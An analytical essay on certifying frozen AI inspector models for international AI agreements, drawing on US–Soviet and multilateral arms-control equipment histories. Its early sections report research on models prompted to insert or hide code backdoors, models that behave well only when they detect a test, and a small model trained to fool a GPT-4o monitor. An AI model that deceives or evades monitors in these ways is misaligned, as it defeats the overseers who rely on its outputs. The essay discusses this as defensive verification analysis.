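The opponents in these games are weaker than a state would be. Engels and colleagues only prompted models to deceive, whereas a government could spend months training a model against a particular inspector. Their backdoors were in short programs and were often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread across many files. Backdoor Code's scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though it would be useless as a treaty inspector.

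*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, so experience outside the laboratory doesn't fill these gaps.

A real inspector, however, would have advantages the Guards lacked. It could re-run the host's computations and ask for more files, and the host could not alter a record after committing to its hash. The inspector also would not have to catch everything. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

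### Where checking is easier than doing

A weak inspector might still be good enough because checking work is often easier than doing it. Most people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues added a critic, judges that could not solve most of the logic puzzles could still confirm a specific inconsistency once the critic had pointed it out.

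An inspector that has fallen behind can still check a claim when the evidence for it is short. For example, someone who claims that a program contains a forbidden function can show the inspector that function. But treaty compliance consists largely of claims that something is absent, and when a host claims that a program contains no forbidden function, the inspector has to search the whole program.

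A host with something to hide can make the search harder by choosing what to emphasise and how to arrange it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single AI or human adviser argued for an answer to a human judge. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Some facts are impossible to establish from a single record, however capable the inspector is. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test produces the same test transcript as a model that always behaves well. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the limit for any monitor that sees one record:

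highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on honest and on rule-breaking records. The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two kinds of record are, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0, no monitor can do better than chance. The remedy is to let the inspector run the system again under different conditions and compare the results. In Xu's tests, accuracy stayed at 50.4% when models were only told to imagine the other run, and reached 90% with an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two.

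Xu also found that models failed to make full use of the evidence they had. The task was to spot when a system had given one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. More capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Telling the models exactly what to check closed 61% of the shortfall. Good instructions may therefore keep an inspector useful for longer, and some checks are better done by ordinary software.

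The parties could also put the burden of proof on the host by treating "unsure" as a failed inspection. A host would then gain nothing by submitting code that the inspector can't analyze, and would have a reason to write code that it can. As the inspector went out of date, it would fail more honest work instead of approving more violations, provided it still returned "unsure" for code it couldn't analyze.

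### Three ways an inspector goes out of date

The tolerable gap covers only the first way an inspector can go out of date, which is by becoming too weak for what it inspects. This happens gradually, and the parties can anticipate it by tracking frontier AI capabilities.

A frozen model also lacks information about techniques invented after its freeze date, so it may overlook a violation or mistake a normal new method for one. A single invention could cause such errors even if general capability had hardly changed. The parties could give the model a written briefing, which is much easier to approve than new weights because both sides can read every word. But a briefing can't describe techniques the host has kept secret. Cankaya's design partly compensates by keeping old records available, so that the monitor can have newer software examine them later.

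An inspector fails most abruptly when someone discovers a weakness that lets a host mislead it. This can happen even to an inspector close to the frontier. METR reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o after being trained directly against it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters. Larger models are not reliably harder to attack either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists conflicting findings, including one study that found no link between size and resistance to attack within model families.

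A newly discovered weakness in the inspector can invalidate its certificate overnight. The inspector's weights and test results haven't changed, but the monitor can no longer rely on a "true" verdict. Earlier verdicts also become doubtful if the host could already have known about the weakness. Retraining the model to remove the weakness means certifying it again. A host that finds a weakness first has every reason to keep quiet, so the monitor could go on trusting a broken inspector for months.

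### Why average accuracy is a poor acceptance test

Governments can overestimate an inspector's reliability if they accept it because it gets, for example, 97% of test cases right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of them scored 80.5%.

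The questions make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five test models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for reading code. But small error rates add up over an inspection. Rowstron's example allows 40 questions in an audit. If an inspector is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 30% chance of answering all 40 correctly. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

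A host can also choose how to write and arrange its files, so it will look for a version the inspector gets wrong. An acceptance test should therefore include several versions of each case, both honest and dishonest, and count a case as passed only if the inspector is right on every version every time.

The test itself needs checking by some means other than asking a model. Xu had two leading models review an earlier set of 40 test scenarios, and the models approved all 40. A simple statistical test then showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a flaw that invalidated three of Xu's findings.

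### Rough values for the tolerable gap

The values below are estimates for planning, not measurements, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They assume that nobody has found a way to mislead the inspector.

| Inspection task | What makes it harder over time | Estimated tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a model against an approved list | New hardware and software | No practical limit |
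| Telling training from inference | New training methods and disguises | 6 doublings |
| Judging whether code does what the host declared | Stronger authors and unfamiliar methods | 3 doublings |
| Judging whether a new model is dangerous | The growing abilities of the frontier itself | 1 doubling |

The estimate of one doubling relies on the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, where the older model already needed help at 1.3 doublings. The estimate of three doublings for code is more of a guess. Guards in Backdoor Code coped with the whole range of opponents, but only against simple attacks. The estimate of six doublings is based on how little general capability matters for distinguishing training from inference, and no experiment supports that exact number.

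An inspector that was at the frontier on its freeze date falls one doubling behind after 3.6 months at the recent pace, or seven months at the older one. It falls three doublings behind after about 11 or 21 months. At either pace, a model that took a year to certify would therefore be too old to judge new models on its first day of use. At the recent pace, it would also be slightly too old to check code.

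## How long the United States and Russia took to agree on inspection equipment

No government has certified an inspector model, so any estimate of how long certification would take has to start from other equipment that rivals have accepted from each other. The fullest record comes from the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. For each device, the useful dates are when the two sides accepted the need for it, when they specified it, when both had tested it and when inspectors first used it. Treaties and official histories usually include the dates of agreements, but rarely the date when the host finished its own tests.

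### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

Until the late 1980s, the two countries checked each other's nuclear forces from outside, mainly with satellites and other intelligence, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both sides to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Once the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories.

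The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Urals. The factory there had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Missiles left the factory in closed canisters inside railcars, so the inspectors had to check that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 did not hold an SS-20. The treaty permitted imaging equipment for this purpose, and the United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough to scan a railcar.

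The inspectors started work without the equipment. On their first day, in July 1988, they began patrolling the factory's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitoring every vehicle that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of an official history of the US inspection agency. By the end of June 1989, the agency had carried out 245 inspection missions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

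CargoScan was still a long way from use that June. The official history, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the remaining steps. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings. The Americans had to ship the machine to the site and test its operation and safety. Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures.

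On 21 December 1989, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which authorised the equipment and set out how inspectors could use it. Two months later, in February 1990, the Americans declared the scanner ready, but the Soviets disagreed. They still had concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, Lifflander (2015), an inspector at the site, adds that they worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design. These are the usual concerns of host certification.

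On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, so both sides agreed to hold the railcar in a building on the American site while their governments talked. On 9 March, Soviet officials announced that it would leave unscanned. The American commander then used a fallback provision in the treaty to ask them to open the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

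US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official history, the experts spent five days there and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. The scanner could still do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning railcars.

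That was 22 months after the treaty took effect and almost 28 months after its signature. The treaty was meant to let each side set up its permanent monitoring system within six months. The parties missed that target, so the memorandum stated that they could also install agreed equipment after the sixth month.

Lifflander calls CargoScan the only element of verification that was behind schedule, and blames its technical complexity and the long negotiation over details. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 1989 that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" during the treaty's first year, and that the complexity of some instruments had caused delays.

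The dispute also shows that a signed agreement can do little to make a host cooperate. The American commander cited the treaty and the memorandum point by point, but the Soviets controlled the railcar and could decline to move it into the scanner. A government with doubts about an inspector model could similarly decline to give it any files.

### Neutron detectors, flashlights and tape measures

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 missile bases to SS-25 bases, and the United States feared that an SS-25 canister on its launcher might conceal an SS-20. The SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector outside the canister.

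The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two sides turned this into a test. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings. The two sides agreed on the full procedure in the December 1989 memorandum. The official history gives no date for the first ordinary inspection that used the detectors.

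The memorandum also contains a timetable for approving the detectors, one of the few that rival powers have ever written down:

1. The monitor brings three detectors into the host's country, and the host chooses one to buy.
2. Thirty days after receiving it, the host states whether inspectors may use detectors of that kind.
3. The host examines the other two, starting 30 to 90 days after delivery and finishing within five days. It may partly dismantle them while the monitor watches, as long as it does no damage.
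4. The monitor checks that the detectors still work. It may begin its benchmark measurements within 48 hours of the examination.

The whole process takes about five to 14 weeks. The memorandum is dated after the benchmark measurements it refers to, so it probably records steps the two sides had already taken. The detectors then stayed near the host's airport in a store that neither side could open alone. Inside the store, they were in containers with the monitor's locks and seals.

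The memorandum formally added even hand-held flashlights and magnetic compasses to the list of agreed items. It also shows that the parties sometimes chose direct inspection over instruments that would have required more negotiation. They agreed not to weigh vehicles at Votkinsk, and the host opened the larger ones for inspectors instead. At Magna, Utah, where the Soviet inspectors had no X-ray scanner, the Americans let them see and measure the larger missile stages directly.

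Either side could end the arrangement at Magna. The parties would then have had nine months to agree on how to use a scanner there, and installation could not begin until the host had design information showing that the machine had no functions unrelated to the treaty. The same rule applied to all inspection equipment, and no language model could meet it literally. If the host found that an item had an unrelated function, and the inspectors failed to persuade it otherwise, the item could not go to the site.

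The next major treaty, START, drew on this experience and already had equipment lists in its annexes when the two countries signed it in 1991. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* gives each side the right to install listed items, such as television cameras, at the other's monitored factories. START kept the 30-day rule for neutron detectors, so the monitor delivered a sample of each item and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. During these checks the host's escorts took the readings while the inspectors watched, which gave the host more control over the instrument. START did not take effect until 1994, but the break-up of the Soviet Union explains the delay better than any problem with equipment.

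New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, set shorter deadlines. It covered some exchange of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, and each side needed playback equipment to read the other's recordings. The first demonstration of that equipment was due within 180 days of the treaty taking effect on 5 February 2011, or by early August. The treaty sets this deadline but does not record when the demonstration took place. Playback equipment was also familiar by then, since START had provided for it two decades earlier.

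New START treated silence as consent on one routine matter, the types of aircraft that inspectors would use. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* gave each side five days after the treaty took effect to list its types, and a type counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. Governments are unlikely to accept an inspector model this way, but they might accept a spare part or a new copy of an approved model.

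### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

None of these devices had to establish what was inside a warhead. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, past treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only through agreed counting rules. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that an object in a sealed container was a warhead.

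Radiation detectors can do this in principle, because the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead gives off neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But the same radiation can reveal how the warhead is built, so the host cannot let the monitor see the measurements.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures around the detector that releases only an agreed result. Suppose the parties agree that a genuine warhead of some type must contain more than a certain mass of plutonium. The detector measures the object, and a processor behind the barrier compares the measurement with that threshold. The monitor sees a green light if the object passes or a red light if it fails, but never learns the mass. An inspector model limited to a few permitted answers works on the same principle.

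The threshold is an example of an attribute, a property that the parties expect every genuine item to have. Mayhew and colleagues write that the permitted range for an attribute is difficult to set, because a narrow range reveals more about the warhead's design, while a wide range makes it easier to pass off other radioactive material as a warhead.

The alternative is for the device to record a template, the radiation from one item that both sides accept as genuine, and then report only whether later items match it. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Sandia developed around 2000, does this with gamma rays. Templates avoid the problem of choosing a range, but the parties need a way to be sure the original item is genuine, such as picking it at random from deployed weapons. No treaty has specified Sandia's system, so it has no approval date to compare with the others.

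The longest joint effort on attributes was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to place surplus weapons material under the agency's inspection. They developed a system that could confirm key characteristics of the material from behind an information barrier, but by 2002 they had worked out possible approaches only for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the outcome to lost political momentum and to unanswered questions about how to authenticate the equipment and what would make the removal of material irreversible.

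Britain and Norway then worked together from 2007 to 2015 on how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. From 2015 to 2019, they continued with the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which developed concepts and ran exercises. These countries were friendly, and none of the projects was developing equipment for an existing treaty. As of April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues call some of the warhead systems "somewhat mature", but no treaty has used any of them.

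### Whoever holds the device last could have altered it

An information barrier good enough to protect the host's secrets also hides the evidence the monitor would use to check the result, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. A green light could mean that the object is a warhead or that someone has wired the light to come on every time.

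Each side can remove its own doubts by examining the device in private. The trouble is that each then has to hand it over. If the monitor examines it last, the host cannot rule out a hidden transmitter. If the host examines it last, the monitor cannot rule out a rigged light. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, therefore propose a procedure that gives both sides confidence in the same device:

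1. Both sides design the device together and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host carries out its certification on several finished copies.
3. The monitor chooses at random one copy for the inspection and one or more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
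6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has approved every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the monitor picks. The monitor cannot privately examine the copy in use, but the host didn't know in advance which copy that would be.

The strength of this protection depends on how many copies the monitor examines. Suppose the host prepares ten and the monitor takes three home to examine. The host's best strategy is to tamper with two, which gives it about a 13% chance that a tampered copy goes into use and all three examined copies are clean. The monitor has about a 53% chance of finding a tampered copy among its three. These figures assume that examination always reveals tampering, which is optimistic for complicated electronics.

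The procedure also requires both sides to guard the devices continuously between selection and use, which MacArthur and colleagues admit could become cumbersome and expensive. They consider the practicalities of random selection poorly understood, and they assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

The joint test at the host's site may be the hardest step. A proper test would use objects whose contents the monitor knows but about which the device has no information. For a warhead detector, those objects are kilograms of weapons material that only the host can supply, and the test would take place in a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues saw no easy way to put a test object in the device without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals, but it would not test the detectors themselves.

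An inspector model avoids some of these difficulties. Each side can study its own copy of the weights for as long as it likes, since a hash can confirm that the copy in use is identical. The parties can also write thousands of test programs, with and without violations, without using anyone's secrets. But the hash check is only as trustworthy as the computer that runs it, and whoever last had custody of that computer could have tampered with it. Random selection would therefore still be useful for the enclosure.

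The model itself fails MacArthur and colleagues' more basic requirement that both sides refuse any "black box", meaning any part of the device that they do not fully understand. Even a model's developer does not fully understand its weights. Joint development would let both sides see the training data and code, but they still would not fully understand the weights.

### How much of the delay was technical

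The table brings the dates together. Where it has "no date", the treaties and histories do not supply one.

| Equipment | Need accepted | Specified | Tested by both sides | First treaty use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF tape measures | December 1987 | December 1987 | No date | July 1988 | Little delay |
| INF neutron detectors | December 1987 | Procedures signed December 1989 | Joint benchmark, summer 1989 | No date | Benchmarks and procedures |
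| INF X-ray scanner | December 1987 | December 1989 | Joint review, March 1990 | End of March 1990 | Complexity, then a dispute over safety and secrecy |
| START listed equipment | 1991 | 1991 | No date | No date, but after the treaty took effect in 1994 | Break-up of the Soviet Union |
| New START telemetry playback | 2010 | 2010 | Demonstration due by August 2011 | No date | None recorded |
| Trilateral Initiative system | 1996 | Concepts only, by 2002 | Never | Never | Lost momentum and unsolved authentication |
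| UK–Norway work | 2007 | Research only | Never | Never | No treaty to use it |

For the X-ray scanner, technology and politics are hard to separate. Construction, shipping, testing and paperwork took most of the 22 months, but the histories do not record how long each took. In the last month, the Americans had a machine they considered ready, and the two sides still disagreed about how it would operate and what it might reveal. These were real technical questions, but the two sides settled them in five days once the foreign ministers were involved.

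Both governments had reasons to settle quickly. According to Lifflander, opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, were using the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace, and the Soviet Defence Ministry threatened to fine the factory for late deliveries. Work on warhead equipment was under no comparable pressure. For example, no missile shipments were held up while the Trilateral Initiative continued.

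Politics was not the only cause of delay with the warhead equipment. A decade after the initiative ended, MacArthur and colleagues still regarded joint development as only partly demonstrated, and knew of no comprehensive study of what testing a host could allow on its own site. The need to keep the measurements secret and still convince the monitor held up the warhead equipment, not the physics. MacArthur and colleagues note that inspectors already used very similar detectors, widely and successfully, on nuclear waste and spent fuel.

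Governments stopped trying to certify such equipment, or never had a treaty that required them to finish, so the three decades since 1996 do not show how long certification takes. A determined effort might have taken five years or 15, and the record is not enough to tell which.

Of the devices that came into use, the simple and familiar ones did so first. Inspectors could use tape measures as soon as they arrived, while the scanner took almost two years. Brotz's explanation is that people can check a simple device by looking at it or X-raying it, but cannot check software that way. The simple devices could also reveal fewer secrets, which may be part of the reason. An inspector model has both problems, since it is extremely complex and has to read the host's most sensitive material.

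If an inspector model took 22 months to enter use, as the scanner did after the treaty took effect, it would start 6.1 doublings behind the frontier at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.1 behind at the older seven-month pace. Either gap would be too large for checking code, if the estimated tolerable gap of three doublings is right. But governments could prepare buildings and procedures before they froze a model, so not all 22 months would count. The first scans came just over three months after the memorandum of December 1989, which is 0.9 doublings at the recent pace. That figure understates the delay, because the Americans had designed the scanner well before the memorandum. A realistic comparison would use a period somewhere between three and 22 months.

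Unlike any inspector model, the scanner also did not go out of date after approval. An SS-20 still had two stages in 2001, so a machine that could count them in 1990 could still count them just as well. The Americans kept monitoring Votkinsk under the INF Treaty until 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so the long wait was followed by up to 11 years of use.

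## How standing inspection regimes approve and update their equipment

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk never needed replacing, but other inspection regimes had accepted equipment that became outdated, and they had to decide whether to accept the next generation. These regimes are the closest precedents for recertifying an inspector model.

### Joint certification under the Open Skies Treaty

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph whatever was in the open. It took effect in 2002 and grew to 34 members. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

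The Open Skies Treaty limited how much detail sensors could record. The limit for ordinary cameras was 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that should blur into one. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to recognise a military vehicle but not a technical detail such as a tank's antenna. Every sensor also had to be commercially available to all members, so no member could use a secret design.

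A camera records finer detail the lower it flies. The main job of certification was therefore to find the lowest height at which a particular aircraft and camera would stay within the limit. The treaty set out these steps:

1. A country that wants to replace a sensor gives all other members 90 days' notice.
2. The others have ten days from the announcement of a certification event to say whether they will take part. Unless the members agree otherwise, at most 40 experts attend, with no more than four from any country. They receive photographs, descriptions and operating instructions at least 14 days beforehand.
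3. The experts examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner must open panels and compartments where necessary, and the experts must not damage anything.
4. The aircraft flies over a target of black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar that the experts can make out in the picture gives the camera's resolution.
5. The owner and the experts analyse the results together and write a report. If they cannot agree on it, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do.

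Two further rules reduced the work. Members that did not attend could not reject the report, and a country had to present only one aircraft of each type if the others carried identical sensors. Members later added a pre-certification event. According to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* (2016), a country first sent all members technical data and then demonstrated its equipment at the event, so members could raise objections early.

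### Eight years from film to digital cameras

Commercial aerial photographers began replacing film with digital cameras as early as 2000, Spitzer writes. The treaty's members were slow to follow. Their working group on sensors had last met in 1997 and restarted only in February 2005, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) by the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where all members decided how to apply the treaty. Three of the commission's technical decisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, which gave the group a deadline for rewriting them.

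Work on rules for digital cameras began in 2006. According to *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015), it was difficult because software can sharpen a digital image, whereas nobody can add detail to a film negative after developing it. A digital camera might therefore pass the test over the black and white bars and still give its owner pictures with a resolution better than 30 centimetres after processing.

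The group reviewed the available camera designs. Some cameras scan the ground in lines and can nearly double their resolution by using two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel. The experts found no physical way to verify that this mode was off, so they eventually banned all line-scanning cameras. Other cameras stitch together pictures from several lenses. Polish experts used more than 2,000 measurements by almost 110 observers to check whether the overlaps were sharper than the rest of the picture. They found no difference, so the group allowed these cameras. It also required crews to save their pictures in one common file format and erase all other data at the end of each mission.

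The commission adopted the main rules in May 2010, but that did not put digital cameras into use. *Transition to the Digital Future* (Simmons, 2010) records that a month later the working group's chair reported that most members had no definite plans to switch, mainly because of the cost. From January 2011 to July 2012, the commission could not take any decisions. Spitzer attributes the deadlock to a disagreement between Greece and Turkey over whether each agenda should mention Cyprus's application to join.

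Russia hosted the first certification of a digital camera in September 2013, with 58 experts from 22 countries, though Spitzer dates the certification to 2014. Orych calls the certification ultimately successful, but it raised new technical problems that the working group had to deal with promptly. The first observation flight with the camera took place over Poland in July 2014, about eight years after work on the rules began and just over four years after the commission adopted them.

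Eight years would be about 27 doublings at the recent pace of AI progress. The members also had an easier task than the parties to an AI agreement would. The 30-centimetre limit did not change, so the new cameras did not have to outperform the old ones, whereas the main reason to replace an inspector model is to get a more capable one.

### The American refusal of 2018

Russia approved the first money for two new Tu-214 observation aircraft in 2006 and rolled out the first in 2011, according to Spitzer. Neither came up for certification until September 2018, at Kubinka near Moscow. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that they carried a digital camera that treaty members had approved in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. Before that approval, Russia had run about 300 flight and ground tests over three years and shared the results with all members, a Russian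 official told Russian Aviation.

On 11 September, the United States was the only one of the 23 countries taking part at Kubinka that declined to sign the report. It gave no explanation that day. A Russian official said the head of the American delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington. A week later, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told a Senate committee that the United States "had to consult with some additional technical experts". The United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing.

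The refusal may have had a technical reason. Every combination of aircraft and camera needed its own minimum height, so the 2016 approval did not settle everything about the Tu-214. But Thompson didn't explain what the experts had discussed or why they hadn't discussed it earlier. Steffan Watkins, a security analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *US Denies Russian Plane Permission* (2018), saw no technical or treaty-related reason for the refusal.

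There is also evidence of political pressure. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*, members of Congress tried in 2014 to ban spending on certifying new Russian aircraft or sensors, even if they met the treaty's requirements. In the *Cotton Statement on Dispute over Open Skies Treaty* (2018), issued the day after the refusal, Senator Tom Cotton dismissed Russia's protest by pointing to Russia's own limits on flights over Kaliningrad, which Washington had long considered a violation. This does not prove that the administration withheld its signature to win a concession, and Russia made no visible one on Kaliningrad in those 13 days.

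The case shows how easily a government could use certification as leverage. The United States could wait until Russia had built the aircraft and the experts had finished their work, and then refuse certification without giving a reason. No member was flying that year, because Georgia had blocked the annual distribution of flights in a dispute with Russia over Georgia's breakaway regions. The refusal therefore did the United States very little harm, but it also put little pressure on Russia, which could not have used the aircraft anyway.

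The United States was also alone against 22 other countries, including its own allies. That may have helped keep the dispute short, although no source confirms it. In an agreement between two governments, a party that refused to certify would not be outnumbered.

Leverage of this sort can also affect countries it isn't aimed at. In August 2018, the United States passed a law that withheld money for American participation in decisions to introduce infrared and radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty. Spitzer points out that this mattered to Germany, which was planning an aircraft with an infrared camera and would need approval for it.

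### How the IAEA replaces its cameras

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It uses cameras to monitor places such as fuel stores between inspectors' visits. Mayhew and colleagues note that the agreements most countries have with the agency explicitly provide for cameras and seals. A country therefore accepts surveillance in principle when it signs, and the agency decides which instruments to authorise. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency either has instruments developed or tests products already on the market.

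Replacing the agency's surveillance cameras shows how long an equipment update can take even without a vote by every member. The agency started the project in March 2005 by hiring two contractors. A newsletter from ISPO (2006), the office that manages American technical support for the agency's inspections, lists four phases: conceptual design, detailed design, prototype development, and prototype construction and testing. The new system had to take a picture every second, use very little power, resist tampering and survive radiation. The contractors finished the first phase in April 2006 and expected to finish the second that December.

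The agency was installing the cameras by October 2014. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reports that they took more than five years to develop and that the agency planned to replace over 1,200 older cameras within the next four to five years. If it did, the move to the new cameras took 13 to 15 years from the first contracts.

Besides the problems with the cameras, Hadfi mentions that the engineers had to find ways to reuse outdated infrastructure at the nuclear sites. The agency also had to agree on procedures for sharing the system, so that governments and other inspectorates could review the pictures independently.

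The software for reviewing the pictures lasted even longer. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, reports that inspectorates used it for more than two decades, although the agency's contractors demonstrated a sample interface for a successor in 2006. By the end, the old program had become hard to maintain and poorly suited to the work.

### Duct tape and the chemical weapons inspectors

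The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants and weapons stores around the world. They may use only the types of equipment on a list approved by the conference of all member states, which normally decides by consensus. The conference adopted the first list on 23 May 1997, less than a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although preparations had begun years before.

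After a year of inspections, the staff asked for more equipment. The OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) includes a sun hat, a miner's lamp that would leave inspectors' hands free, and duct tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits. The staff submitted these items again in April 1999. Members approved them only on 30 November 2010, just over 12 years after the first request, when they adopted the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010).

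The documents do not give a reason. The 1998 proposal also included surveillance cameras and devices for tracking items remotely, which governments had more cause to worry about, and these may plausibly have held up the harmless items. Some changes were approved separately. The same proposal included a request that members not exclude digital photography, and according to the 2010 list, digital instant cameras were approved in October 2008, ten years later.

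The 2010 approval also took more than two and a half years. Members requested a review of the list in April 2008, and the staff sent them a full draft in March 2010. The members' comments, a corrected draft and two rounds of approval took another eight months.

Replacing one model with another of an approved type is much quicker. The staff buy an item that meets the existing specifications, announce it and start using it 30 days later. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026) covers a magnifying glass, a bag, a head lamp and an Apple AirTag, and the staff issued similar notices every year from 2021 to 2024. Members do not vote on the new items, but they can ask to examine them. A country that is refused access to an item may forbid its use on its territory.

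A broad category makes upgrades quick, but it can also admit equipment that works quite differently from what members had in mind when they approved the category. The staff listed the AirTag under satellite positioning equipment, for example, although an AirTag finds its position mainly through other people's Apple devices nearby.

Inspectors' instruments identify chemicals partly by comparing their measurements with an OPCW database. Outside experts check proposed new entries, and a council of member states approves them in batches. A new entry lets an approved instrument recognise another chemical without changes to the instrument.

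The OPCW sends samples from inspections to designated laboratories, which earn that status by correctly analysing test samples whose contents they don't know. They must take such a test at least once a year and maintain good results across their last three tests. A laboratory that does badly receives no real samples until its results improve. This procedure is the most similar to certifying an inspector model, because it tests skill at a task instead of comparing a device with a specification.

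### Monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not taken effect, but its preparatory organisation already runs most of a planned network of 321 stations. The stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Member states jointly set the technical requirements. The organisation's staff certify each station when it meets them, and check it again after a major equipment change.

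Member states therefore do not have to vote on every new sensor. Because stations send data continuously, engineers can also compare a new sensor's readings with the old one's before relying on it. The time from planning a station to certifying it is a poor measure of how long approval takes, because much of that time is spent on construction, sometimes in Antarctica or on remote islands.

### Does the consent rule explain the delay?

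These regimes differ in who makes the final decision. In Open Skies, every country that attended a certification could block it, and the commission of all members had to agree on the rules beforehand. The OPCW needs its member states' approval for a new type of equipment but not for a new model. The IAEA chooses its own cameras, and the test ban organisation's staff apply requirements that member states have already set.

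The miner's lamp is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because the same simple object came under two rules. Approval took 12 years when all members had to agree to the type. In 2026, the staff could introduce a new model with 30 days' notice. The comparison is imperfect because accepting a new type is a bigger decision than accepting another model of an approved type. But evaluating a lamp does not take 12 years, so its complexity cannot explain the delay.

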